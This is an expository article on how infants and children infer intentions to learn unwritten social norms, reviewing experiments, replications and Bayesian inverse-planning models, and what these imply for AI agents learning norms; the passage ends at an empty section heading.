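# How Children Learn Unwritten Norms by Reading Intentions, and What This Implies for AI

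## Norms, intentions and the newcomer's problem

Every human group has unwritten rules, and children learn many of them before they can read, largely by watching other people and working out what they intend. Psychologists have studied how children understand rules since at least the 1930s, when Jean Piaget wrote about children's games. AI researchers took up the question much later, once they began to build agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) and use them in workplaces and online communities that have their own customs.

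*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of a new member of staff on their first day in a care home's common room. The people there have their own ways of crossing the room without disturbing residents, changing the television channel and lining up for snacks. No handbook covers these norms, so the newcomer has to learn them from what other people do and from the looks, corrections and reprimands that follow a mistake. Colleagues expect the newcomer to learn reasonably quickly and to start correcting others. A care robot in the same room would face the same task.

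### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared standard of what a group allows, requires or forbids, which members maintain by reacting to breaches. Any reaction that leaves the rule-breaker worse off is a sanction, from a frown to exclusion. This definition of a norm is close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), which covers theft and broken promises as well as how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk. Researchers who build tests for machines still disagree about exactly what such a definition should include.

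If everyone in the care home brushes their teeth before breakfast, that is a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses tooth-brushing to show why a regular pattern of behaviour does not amount to a norm. People brush whether or not they expect others to. A norm can also exist when few people are seen following it. The same entry recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's observations of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who had a norm of sharing but hunted alone to avoid having to share their catch. Someone counting acts of sharing would have found few, and might have wrongly concluded that the Ik had no such norm.

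A locked kitchen door physically keeps residents out, but a norm against entering leaves them able to go in. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy in *Developing an understanding of normativity*, part of what makes something a norm is that people could do otherwise but think they should not. The difference between what people can't do and what they shouldn't do is less obvious to a beginner than it sounds. In *The early development of the normative mind*, Paulus and Schmidt describe a study by Andrew Shtulman and Jonathan Phillips in which preschoolers called physically unlikely events immoral and immoral acts impossible.

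Preferences are harder to tell apart from norms, because the two can look the same to an observer. A resident who always takes the window seat may simply like the light, in which case she has no reason to object to a visitor who prefers the sofa. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) in *Normativity*, a norm applies to anyone in the same position, including the person who holds it. It also outlasts the wishes of the moment, though it can still depend on context. For example, the norm against hitting people doesn't apply in a boxing ring.

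A spoken instruction such as "Please sit over there" applies to one person at one moment, and the nurse may only need the space for a trolley. Experiments can raise the same problem. In one study, American children gave away more of their rewards when the experimenter told them that giving 80 per cent was normal or right. House and Tomasello, in *Modeling social norms increasingly influences costly sharing in middle childhood*, point out that the children may have taken this as an instruction. In their own experiment, run before that study came out, an adult gave the message on video, which makes this misreading less likely.

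Norms can also be moral, concerning welfare, justice and rights, or conventional, like greetings, table manners and the rules of games, which could have turned out differently. Young children treat the two kinds differently. In a study that Schmidt and Rakoczy review, three-year-olds objected to a broken convention more when the offender belonged to their own group, but group membership made no difference when the offender destroyed someone's property. In another study, when a physical constraint left a person no choice, children did not blame them for breaking a moral norm but still criticised them for breaking a convention, though less than usual. Four-year-olds made this distinction more clearly than three-year-olds. Whether the two kinds differ in nature remains open, since some theorists hold that they differ only in the emotions that usually accompany them.

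An arbitrary norm, which some authors call a "silly rule", is an enforced norm with no practical benefit of its own, such as a dress code. Arbitrary norms are a narrower category than conventional ones. Driving on the left is conventional because people could drive on the right instead, but it isn't arbitrary because it prevents crashes. Arbitrary norms matter to the study of learning because a newcomer cannot work them out by asking what would be useful.

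Another distinction, which applies to all of these, is between what most people do, which psychologists call descriptive norms, and what most people approve or disapprove of, which they call injunctive norms. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) drew this distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, a paper on littering, and argued that the two can conflict. The word "norm" as defined above means the injunctive sort. House and Tomasello found that the difference affects behaviour. They let 238 German children aged 6 to 11 choose between three rewards each for themselves and an unknown child, or five for themselves and one for the other. Before choosing, the children watched a video of an adult. Hearing which option was "the right thing" swayed them more than hearing what most people choose or hearing that there was a rule.

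Adults can misjudge what their own group approves of. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms cites a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

### Intention, imitation and emulation

A newcomer watching a colleague cannot tell from the movements alone what the colleague is doing. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, observe that the same hand motion may be giving an object, lending it, returning it or selling it. The difference lies in the intention, which they define as a plan of action that someone chooses in pursuit of a goal. An intention therefore has two parts, the goal and the means. A person cutting up a box may be opening it or making kindling, and the movements and the plan of cutting are the same in both cases, but the goals differ.

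Sometimes a person's goal includes how it is achieved. Tomasello and colleagues imagine a child who approaches a closed box with new scissors. They suggest testing what she wants by opening the box before she gets there. She will be pleased if she only wanted it open, but upset if she wanted to cut it open herself.

Anyone who copies another person faces the same ambiguity. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* distinguishes emulation, in which learners try to reach the same outcome as the person they watch, from imitation, in which they repeat that person's actions. Suppose a care worker carries a tray from the kitchen to the far table and goes the long way round, behind the television. An emulator would take the short way, while an imitator would take the detour. If the worker was avoiding a wet patch on the floor, the imitator has wasted some steps. But if staff in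 this home never walk between the residents and the screen, the emulator has delivered the tray but broken a norm.

So a learner who attends only to results will miss norms about how to do things, and the norms of the common room are mostly of this kind. *NormAct* (2026) tests AI agents on the same distinction. In each of its scenes, the agent can reach an ordinary goal either in a way that respects an unstated norm or in a way that breaks it. Copying everything is a safer way to learn norms, but the learner will also copy what people do by accident, out of habit or for reasons that no longer apply the next day. Children tend to copy, to the point of overimitation, in which they reproduce actions that *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes as unnecessary to the task.

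### The newcomer's problem

Li and colleagues state the problem exactly enough to run it on a computer. A group has a norm *n* that the newcomer cannot see. For each act, the norm fixes a value *w*, which is 1 if the group permits the act and 0 if it does not. The sanction is

$$\omega = 1 - w,$$

so every forbidden act draws a sanction and no permitted act does. The newcomer sees the room, what everyone does and who receives a sanction. Its reward at each step is

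$$R = R_{task} - \lambda\omega,$$

where the first term rewards progress on its own errand and *λ* is the price of a sanction against itself. It has to learn enough about *n* to finish its errands without breaches, including in situations it has not met before.

This is an easy version of the problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their norms never change and their sanctions are immediate and public. Even so, many different rules can fit the same evidence. Suppose a care worker sits down in the armchair by the window one afternoon with a cup of tea, before the residents have had theirs, and the talk in the room stops. Five features of the act might matter: the person sitting is staff, the chair is the one by the window, it is afternoon, there is tea, and the residents are still waiting for theirs. If a rule can forbid any combination of one or more of these features, then 2⁵ − 1 = 31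 different rules fit what happened.

The next morning another care worker sits in the same chair, again with tea and again before the residents, and nobody minds. If the group never lets a breach pass, this eliminates the 15 of the 31 rules that don't mention the afternoon, leaving 16. Tolerated behaviour is therefore evidence too, although it is easy to overlook because nothing happens. But real acts have far more than five features, and real groups do let breaches pass.

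A newcomer can often ask about a group's norms, and the answers may reveal norms that behaviour conceals, but the newcomer has to know what to ask about. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reading the Room* that norms are dense. A group classes almost everything a person might do as acceptable or not, and its members have put only part of this into words. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe groups whose standards are entirely implicit. An outsider to such a group must notice which acts people perform freely, and which tempting ones they avoid or are penalised for.

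People who punish someone for breaking a norm seldom explain why. They fall silent, keep their distance, withdraw help or leave the person out, and online communities often just remove a post or ignore it. Wynn and colleagues build this into their experiment, where members of a group answer a rule-breaking newcomer with the words "No response." In *NormGym* the offender gets a red X. The newcomer can tell from either signal that something was wrong, but has to work out what it was.

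Hadfield and her co-authors call the skill this requires "normative competence", the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. "Norm knowledge", by contrast, is the ability to say what an existing community approves or disapproves of. A visitor who has read widely about care homes may know their general norms and still sit in the wrong chair.

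### How a language model can pick up a norm

A language model is a program that predicts text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of writing. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make those predictions more accurate. Novels, advice columns and forum arguments are full of remarks about what people find rude or decent, so a model that predicts such writing well has learned a lot about norms without anyone having listed them.

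Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights using a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of material. Developers may supply example answers for the model to reproduce. They may also ask people which of several answers is best and train the model towards the answers those people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. With Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write principles in ordinary language and the model uses them to judge and revise answers. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes human feedback as conveying norms implicitly, through many individual judgements, and a constitution as conveying them explicitly.

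A model can also learn from its context, which is the text (and, for some models, images) it is given while in use, such as instructions, the conversation so far or a log of recent events. If the context contains examples of a pattern, the model can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. In *NormGym*, the context holds the last ten steps of the interaction and a running record of the violations the model has seen. The model loses what it learns this way when the text is gone, unless someone stores a note of it.

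A robot on its first day can learn the customs of this common room only from the context. Wynn and colleagues argue more broadly against fine-tuning. In their view, it aligns a model to a target that its developers fix in advance, but norms change too fast and vary too much between groups for any fixed target to match them. That seems right about local customs, but the earlier training is still useful. A robot trained on a thousand descriptions of people queuing for food has fewer possible rules to consider when it sees residents in a line. Fine-tuning might also teach the general skill of learning norms rather than any particular norm, as Li and colleagues tried to do.

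Earlier training makes success hard to interpret. A robot that joins a queue correctly may have inferred the custom from the people in the room or recalled it from its training text. Experimenters therefore invent norms that models are unlikely to have read about. One norm in *Reading the Room* requires group members to write "brimble" instead of "because".

A three-year-old has read nothing, yet learns the customs of a household and a playground, mostly without deliberate lessons. How do children solve the newcomer's problem when the evidence fits so many rules? Which of their mechanisms do current AI models share, and where do models reach similar behaviour by other means? Can we find out using the tests that psychologists built for children? Schmidt and Rakoczy find it difficult to infer understanding from behaviour even in children, because a child may conform to a norm out of preference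 or fear of a sanction, without understanding that a norm applies. They put more trust in what a child does as a bystander, when someone else breaks the rule and the child has nothing to gain by objecting.

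## How infants and toddlers read the goal behind an action

Infants are too young to object when someone breaks a rule, so psychologists rely on two simpler behaviours. Infants look longer at events that surprise them, and they copy what adults do with objects. In four experiments published between 1995 and 2002, researchers used these behaviours to test whether children under two see an action as a set of movements or as someone's attempt to reach a goal by a chosen means. Each experiment gave a clear result, but each result can also be explained without assuming that the child understands intentions, and some of these alternative explanations have proved stronger than others.

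### Reaching for a toy

In 1998 Amanda Woodward reported experiments in which infants watched an actor reach for one of two toys. The actor repeated the reach until the infant lost interest, which psychologists call habituation. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In some tests the actor reached to the same place as before and grasped the other toy. In others she reached along a new path to the original toy. An infant who remembered only the movement should have found the new path more surprising. Nine-month-olds instead looked longer when she reached for the other toy, and so did six-month-olds in a follow-up. Five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly.

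Woodward tested whether the infants had only remembered the toy because the hand drew their attention to it, without understanding a goal. She repeated the scene with an inanimate object about the size of an arm, and later with one that had digits and closed them on the toy. Infants did not show the pattern with either object. They also do not show it when an actor lets the back of her hand drop onto a toy, which looks accidental. In a later review, Woodward argues that attention and repeated contact do not readily explain such results.

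A finding by Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon is even harder to explain by attention. They habituated infants of five and a half months to an agent who approached the only object present, and then added a second object. The infants did not look longer when the agent approached the new one. Approaching an object should draw attention to it whether or not another object is beside it. But approaching the only object in sight reveals no preference, so an infant who tracks preferences has no reason to expect the agent to approach the same object again.

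Many laboratories have replicated the basic result, which is the firmest of the four. Researchers still disagree about where the ability comes from. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up without help, look equally long at both tests, and the expectation seems to develop between three and five months. That timing suggests that infants come to understand reaching by doing it. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, tested this with reaches that infants cannot yet perform, and argues that they can still work out the goal.

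Looking times are also weak evidence of what a child can do with the information. Experiments suggest that infants reason about goals and helping from about three months, yet toddlers often fail to help people appropriately until well into their second year. The other three experiments therefore measured what children did.

### Finishing what an adult failed to do

Woodward's actor always got the toy, so the infant could see the goal. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) hid the goal by having an adult fail to reach it. He tested forty 18-month-olds in four groups of ten, using five objects built in the laboratory so that no child could know them: a dumbbell that came apart, a box with a recessed button and a stick to press it, a loop that fitted over a prong, a string of beads with a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a post.

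One group watched the adult succeed three times with each object. A second group watched him fail in three different ways. With the box, for example, he missed the button with the stick, first to the left, then to the right, then above it. He gave no sign of failure in his face or words. A third group saw him handle the objects for just as long without attempting anything, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

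Children who had seen only failures completed an average of 4.0 of the five acts, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen successes. The two control groups averaged 1.0 and 1.2. Eight of the ten children in the failure group completed the act with the first object, so they did not need several rounds to catch on. The failure group took only about a second longer than the children who had seen successes.

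The toddlers could copy pointless movements, so they could have copied the adult's misses. In the group that only saw the adult handle the objects, nine of the ten children reproduced at least one of his arbitrary movements, such as sliding the stick along the face of the box. Only two of the other thirty children did so. Toddlers therefore copied useless movements that seemed deliberate but corrected ones that looked like slips.

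Meltzoff then asked whether toddlers could infer the goal from the movements alone. He built a device whose pincers gripped the dumbbell, pulled outwards and slid off, much as the adult's fingers had. Of the thirty toddlers who watched a person fail, 60 per cent pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent of the thirty who watched the machine. Both groups watched closely, and neither seemed frightened. This is good evidence that the movements alone were not enough for toddlers to infer the goal. But no group saw the machine succeed, so the low figure may mean that toddlers do not learn from machines at all, whether or not they see goals in them.

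The main rival explanation concerns affordances, meaning what an object visibly allows someone to do with it. When beads brush the rim of a cylinder and fall outside, a toddler may simply notice that beads can go into cylinders. To test this, Huang, Heyes and Charman, in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, used replicas of Meltzoff's objects with forty London infants aged about 19 months. In a new condition, infants saw each object in its starting state. The experimenter then put up a screen, performed the act behind it and took the screen away to show the result. These infants saw no movement and no trying. (For the box, they only heard the buzzer.)

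A second experiment tested forty infants aged about 17 months. The experimenter held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds, then put them back. The dumbbell had no separate parts to bring together, so he held it still. The table shows the average share of objects with which infants produced the full act, both at any point in the 20 seconds and as their first action.

| What infants saw | 19 months: in 20 seconds | 19 months: first action | 17 months: in 20 seconds | 17 months: first action |
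|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult succeeds | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Adult tries and fails | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Start and result only | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% | 28% |
| Adult handles objects, no attempt | 25% | 12% | – | – |

Infants who saw only the start and the result did about as well as those who saw an adult trying, and Huang and colleagues conclude that learning about the objects may account for the behaviour. But with ten infants in each group, the study could detect only large differences. At 19 months, the infants who saw only the start and the result also did not differ significantly from those who saw no attempt, so the same data could support the opposite conclusion. The infants' first actions are a bigger problem for Meltzoff's reading. A child who knows what the adult was trying to do should presumably do it straight away, but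 only infants who had seen a success usually did.

Watching failed attempts also led children to produce the intended action less often in London than elsewhere, at 54 per cent compared with 80 per cent in Meltzoff's experiment and 72 per cent in one by Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello. Huang and colleagues suggest that their stricter scoring may have put some near misses in a different category. Bellagamba and Tomasello also found that 18-month-olds did better after watching failures than after seeing only the finished result, although the children shown only the result never saw the objects in their starting state. Twelve-month-olds seldom completed a failed attempt.

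The behaviour is therefore fairly well established at 18 months, but researchers disagree about how to explain it. Meltzoff claimed less than his paper's title may suggest. He wrote that his data could not show whether toddlers thought about mental states or only about the goals of actions, and he doubted that 18-month-olds consider the plans people form before acting.

### "There!" and "Woops!"

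In Meltzoff's experiment the children never saw the intended act. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, showed twenty infants the complete actions and varied only what the adult said. The adult performed two-step actions on objects that produced interesting results, marking some of the actions as intentional with "There!" and others as accidental with "Woops!" On their turn, the infants copied almost twice as many of the intentional actions as the accidental ones.

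Affordances do not easily explain this difference, because the infants saw both kinds of action in full, but tone of voice might. A one-year-old may have learned that "Woops!" goes with spills and bumps, and so avoid whatever came just before it without thinking about what the adult meant to do. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, describe an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Andrew Meltzoff that makes this plausible. Eighteen-month-olds saw one adult do something with an object, such as pulling a dumbbell apart, and a second adult respond angrily. The infants then copied the action less, as long as the angry adult could see what they were doing. Since the action was deliberate, the angry reaction alone was enough to reduce copying.

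"Woops!" is much milder than anger, and the dropped-hand result suggests that infants can tell some accidents from deliberate acts without words. The finding is therefore believable, though the sample was only twenty infants and the experiment doesn't show which cue they used. A newcomer learning norms needs to know which acts were unintended and which were unwelcome, and a single exclamation can convey either.

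### The lamp and the blanket

In a study Meltzoff reported in 1988, fourteen-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and switch on a light-box with his forehead. A week later, two-thirds of them did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. None of the infants in a control group did it unprompted.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, proposed that infants had noticed the adult's hands were free. An adult who uses her forehead when she could use her hands may have a reason, so the forehead might be worth trying. If that is right, infants should copy less when the adult has no choice. To test this, the researchers had some infants watch the adult pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands while she lit the lamp. A week later, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen her hands free used their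 heads, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen her hands occupied.

Those percentages amount to nine of the 13 infants in the first group and three of the 14 in the second. If two of the nine had used only their hands, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. Every infant in both groups also touched the lamp by hand at some point, so those who copied the head touch had also found the easier method.

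The researchers call this rational imitation, meaning that infants copy an odd method only when circumstances do not explain why the demonstrator used it. Others have since expressed the inference as a probability calculation. The idea builds on a 1995 study in which Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a shape that went around a barrier to reach another shape. When the researchers removed the barrier, infants looked longer if the shape still made the detour than if it went straight, even though the detour was the familiar movement. Gergely proposes that one-year-olds take a "teleological stance", in which they relate an action to its end result and to the obstacles in the way, and expect the action to be an efficient way of reaching that result. He does not think this requires any idea of a mind.

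Markus Paulus and colleagues offered a simpler account of the lamp result in 2011. They included Harold Bekkering, one of the three researchers behind the blanket experiment. According to Sperotto's summary of their account in *Rationality or Resonance?* (2012), watching an action activates plans for movements that the infant can already make. A one-year-old needs its hands on the table for support when it leans forward to touch a lamp with its forehead. An adult with free hands on the table shows the infant a movement it can match, while an adult wrapped in a blanket does not. On this view, infants copy what their own bodies can easily reproduce, without considering the adult's reasons.

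A year later, Miriam Beisert and colleagues attributed the original difference to distraction, arguing that infants who were staring at the adult's strange blanket paid less attention to her head. In their replication, they gave infants five minutes to get used to the blanket before the demonstration. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* reports that about 70 per cent of them then copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were busy, the same rate as with free hands. Moritz Daum, who led the research group, pointed out that a longer look at the blanket should, if anything, have made the adult's reason for using her head more obvious and reduced copying.

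This result is a serious problem for the original interpretation. It also somewhat weakens the ease-of-movement account, because the adult's hands were still inside the blanket after the warm-up and most infants copied her anyway. Daum's further claim that rational thinking "can be ruled out" as the reason for selective imitation at this age seems too strong. In a different task, 12-month-olds also copied an unusual action more often when an adult chose it freely than when a barrier forced her to use it, and the blanket cannot explain that. The detour experiment involved neither a blanket nor any copying. Still, the lamp experiment is the most contested of the four, and on its own it no longer gives much reason to think that 14-month-olds weigh an adult's options.

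This selectivity may also start later than goal-reading. Sperotto cites work by Norbert Zmyj and colleagues in which infants younger than 12 months did not imitate rationally, and reports that eight-month-olds copied outcomes rather than actions.

### Helpers, hinderers and false beliefs

Two further claims about infants went beyond reading goals, and they have held up less well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another climb a hill to one who pushed the climber back down. Many people took this as a sign that social judgement begins in the first year of life. If so, children would favour helpful behaviour before anyone taught them to, which would give them a head start on moral norms.

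ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run infant experiments to a shared plan, tested the claim. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers (2025)* reports results from 37 laboratories and 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. When the characters helped or hindered a climber, 49 per cent of infants chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In a comparison version, the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, and 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance.

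The largest test so far therefore found no preference for helpers, at least with this hill scene and at these ages. This result does not undermine Woodward's finding, because an infant might understand that the climber wants to reach the top without particularly liking whoever helps.

The other claim was that toddlers anticipate what people will do from what those people believe, even when the belief is wrong. In these experiments, an agent sees where an object is, doesn't see it being removed, and then prepares to reach for it. An eye-tracker records whether the toddler looks to where the agent wrongly thinks the object is before the agent reaches. Early studies found that children did this at around two years old, and later studies found it at 18 months. Other laboratories then failed to reproduce the effect in toddlers, older children and even adults. Adults certainly understand false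 beliefs, so the failure to reproduce the effect in them suggests a problem with the method.

In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a ManyBabies study, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) asked a simpler question, whether toddlers of 18 to 27 months, and adults, look to different places depending on whether an agent knows where something is. They planned to test 520 toddlers and 408 adults. A positive answer would not establish the older claim, because noticing that someone is ignorant is less demanding than tracking what they mistakenly believe. For now, belief-based anticipation in toddlers is best treated as unproven.

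Learning a norm from a demonstration may not require either ability. A newcomer who sees a care worker walk around a wet patch needs to know where she was going and that the floor was wet. The worker's beliefs about the floor usually matter only when they are wrong.

### Which parts of a demonstration could carry a rule

Suppose a care worker carries a tray across the common room. She walks behind the television, keeps her voice down, puts the tray on the left side of the table, knocks a chair on the way and takes a wide step round a wet patch. A newcomer could copy any one or more of these five things, so 31 rules fit what happened, as with the armchair by the window. A learner who recognises that the knock was an accident and that the wet floor explains the wide step is left with three features and 2³ − 1 = 7 rules.

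A learner who can even roughly tell intended actions from accidental ones, and chosen actions from forced ones, therefore needs much less evidence to work out a norm. But this ability is not enough on its own, because people choose to do many things that no rule requires. The worker, for example, may put trays on the left because she is left-handed.

Children also have to decide whether the way someone does something is part of the goal. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello had an adult make a toy mouse hop across a mat with sound effects. When the mouse ended up in a toy house, infants usually put it in the house without the hopping or the noises. When there was no house, they copied the adult's action. The movement was the same in both cases, but without a house, the hopping was the adult's only apparent goal. Many customs, such as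 a bow or a toast, also achieve nothing a newcomer can see, so the manner is the obvious thing to copy.

A learner can also discard too much. Staff in this home may always walk behind the television, but if a newcomer sees this only on a day when the floor in front is wet, the wet floor will seem to explain the detour. The newcomer will then miss the norm. Turner and colleagues note that through the third year children move from copying selectively towards also copying redundant actions, which makes this mistake less likely. For a selective learner, the risk depends on how likely the staff member would be to walk behind the television when the floor is dry.

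## Goal inference as a calculation, and how machines perform it

Cognitive scientists use the term inverse planning for a calculation that infers people's goals from their actions. One of the numbers in this calculation is how likely a care worker is to walk behind the television on a dry day. Someone who wants a tray on the far table plans a route to it. An observer who sees only the route can work backwards and ask which goal would make that route sensible. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) expressed this idea mathematically and tested it against people's judgements. They compare inferring goals to vision, which has to work back from an image to the scene that produced it. In both cases, many causes could have produced the same evidence, so the observer needs prior expectations.

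### A prior, a planner and Bayes' rule

The observer begins with a prior, which is the probability of each possible goal before anything happens. A planner then works out how someone with a given goal would probably act in the situation at hand. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the observer calculates the product for every goal and divides each product by their total.

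Take the adult who lights a lamp with her forehead. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose an infant considers two possibilities: using the head is part of the point, or only the light matters. The prior for the head being part of the point is 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for the light alone. If the head is part of the point, the adult will use it with probability 0.95, whatever her hands are doing. If she only wants light, she will use her head with probability 0.05 when her hands are free and 0.9 when they are holding a blanket. The probability that the head is part of the point then becomes

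$$\text{hands free:}\quad \frac{0.95 \times 0.3}{0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.285}{0.320} \approx 0.89$$

$$\text{hands occupied:}\quad \frac{0.95 \times 0.3}{0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.285}{0.915} \approx 0.31$$

With the blanket, the answer is almost the same as the prior. She would be expected to use her head under either possibility, so the infant learns very little from seeing her do it. It is not evidence that the head doesn't matter. Similarly, a newcomer who sees a detour on a wet day should leave the probability of a norm roughly where it was rather than rule the norm out.

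Repeating a demonstration helps only if the situation is informative. If the demonstrations are independent, a second one with free hands raises the probability from 0.89 to 0.99, while a second one with the blanket raises it only from 0.31 to 0.32. The prior matters too. An infant who started at 0.05 would reach only 0.5 after one demonstration with free hands.

The planner's numbers have to come from somewhere. Baker and colleagues assume that people usually choose the cheapest way to reach a goal, but not always:

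$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C(a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C(a',g)}}$$

Here *C* is the total cost of reaching goal *g* if the person starts with action *a*, and *β* sets how reliably they choose the lowest-cost option. At *β* = 0 they act at random, so an observer can't infer their goals from their actions. Doubling *β* in the lamp example, with the costs unchanged, raises the probability from 0.89 to 0.99, because a more reliable planner is less likely to do something odd by mistake.

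Such numbers are easy to choose after the fact. Infants who were already used to the blanket, for instance, copied the head touch anyway. A defender of the calculation could say that a familiar blanket no longer counts as an obstacle, and lower the 0.9. To test the theory properly, researchers need a setting where they can independently work out how difficult each action is.

### Adults watching aliens in a maze

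Baker and colleagues used mazes, where the effort a route takes is measured by its length. They told 16 adults to expect aliens heading for one of three marked places, then showed them a dot moving across a grid. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal. Every maze had a wall, sometimes with a gap in it.

The most accurate version of the model allowed the alien to change its goal occasionally. Its predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.82 for a version with a single fixed goal, because it had to treat every change of direction as noise. But a simple rule of thumb, that the alien wants whatever it just moved towards, reached 0.96.

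The researchers designed some animations to distinguish the calculation from the rule of thumb. In one, the alien walks round the wall despite a gap in it. Its next few steps lead equally well to place A and place B, so the rule of thumb rates the two about the same. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The lamp example involves the same inference, since the head touch is informative because a hand was available.

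In most of the animations, an observer who did no planning would have given much the same answers as one who did. A high score on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that an adult, a child or a machine is using inverse planning.

The evidence is thinner for infants, who can't give ratings. In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier version of the model accounts for several infant findings, but it predicts only which event should surprise an infant, not by how much. The 2009 model also leaves out beliefs by assuming that the agent can see everything relevant. Baker and colleagues took this simplification from the teleological stance that Gergely proposed for one-year-olds.

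### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), a group that included developmental psychologists, turned the classic infant experiments into a test for machines in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*. They show a program eight short animations of simple shapes moving around a grid, followed by an expected or an unexpected ending. An infant would look longer at the unexpected ending, and a program passes if its predictions are further off for that ending than for the expected one. Guessing scores 50 per cent.

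The benchmark has five kinds of task. A program should expect an agent to keep pursuing the same object when the object moves, as in Woodward's experiment, without assuming that a new agent shares that preference. It should also accept that an agent may settle for another object when a wall surrounds the one it prefers. It should expect an agent to fetch a key only if a removable barrier blocks the way, and to take efficient paths unless that agent has already acted inefficiently.

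Gandhi and colleagues prepared 28,000 practice episodes and trained three neural networks on 80 per cent of them. A year later, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues ran an inverse planner on the same tasks (*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2022). The table gives the percentage of pairs each system judged correctly.

| Task | Three neural networks | Inverse planner |
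|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | 26.3–48.3 | 99.7 |
| Different agents | 48.2–50.3 | 99.2 |
| Preferred object out of reach | 74.0–81.6 | 99.7 |
| Fetching a key, all versions | 67.0–79.9 | 98.5 |
| Fetching a key, barrier blocks the way | 47.1–62.9 | 99.7 |
| Efficient paths, all versions | 82.5–88.8 | 96.0 |
| Efficient paths, agent inefficient before | 50.1–73.8 | 96.6 |

The networks' mistakes show what they had learned instead. Two of them tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object, whichever one it had chosen before. The network that scored 26.3 per cent had learned that the agent preferred a place, the opposite of what Woodward's nine-month-olds seemed to expect. On the key tasks, the networks mostly predicted that the agent would go in a straight line to the object, which worked only when nothing was in the way.

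In 2023, Gala Stojnić and colleagues directly compared infants with AI models. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) summarises the result: infants expected agents to act towards objects, while the models often predicted actions towards locations. Infants and models also differ in how much practice they need. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that infants need only the eight animations, though infants have already spent months watching people.

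Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model starts with no information about an agent's preferences or efficiency, and infers both from the agent's behavior. For example, suppose an observer initially considers every strength of preference between two objects equally likely. After seeing an agent choose the same object eight times, the observer should expect the agent to choose it again with probability 9/10. The model treats an ending as implausible if the agent's apparent goal or efficiency shifts sharply, or if nothing in the model explains what happened.

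This near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers gave the model the exact positions of everything on the grid, while the networks had to learn from images. The researchers also wrote the rules for movement, barriers and keys by hand. The result shows that someone who already has the right theory of agents can get these tasks right from very few examples, but it doesn't explain where the theory comes from.

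Treger and Ullman trained networks to predict where an actor would go after two objects swapped places. In their data, people, animals and hands went to the same object as before, while things like books and suitcases went back to the same place. One network also received a label marking each actor as animate or inanimate, with no explanation of what the label meant. With 320 training examples, it reached perfect accuracy, while a network without the label levelled off at about 80 per cent. The difference was larger with unfamiliar actors, at 100 per cent with the label and 65 without it.

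The label made the task much easier because it determined the correct answer in this artificial world. Still, the second network could have worked out the distinction from the actors' behaviour but mostly failed to. This fits the view that infants benefit from knowing early which things have goals. Other groups have since tried the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with transformers, the kind of network used in language models. The original scores come from small networks trained from scratch, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

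### Putting a planner behind a foundation model

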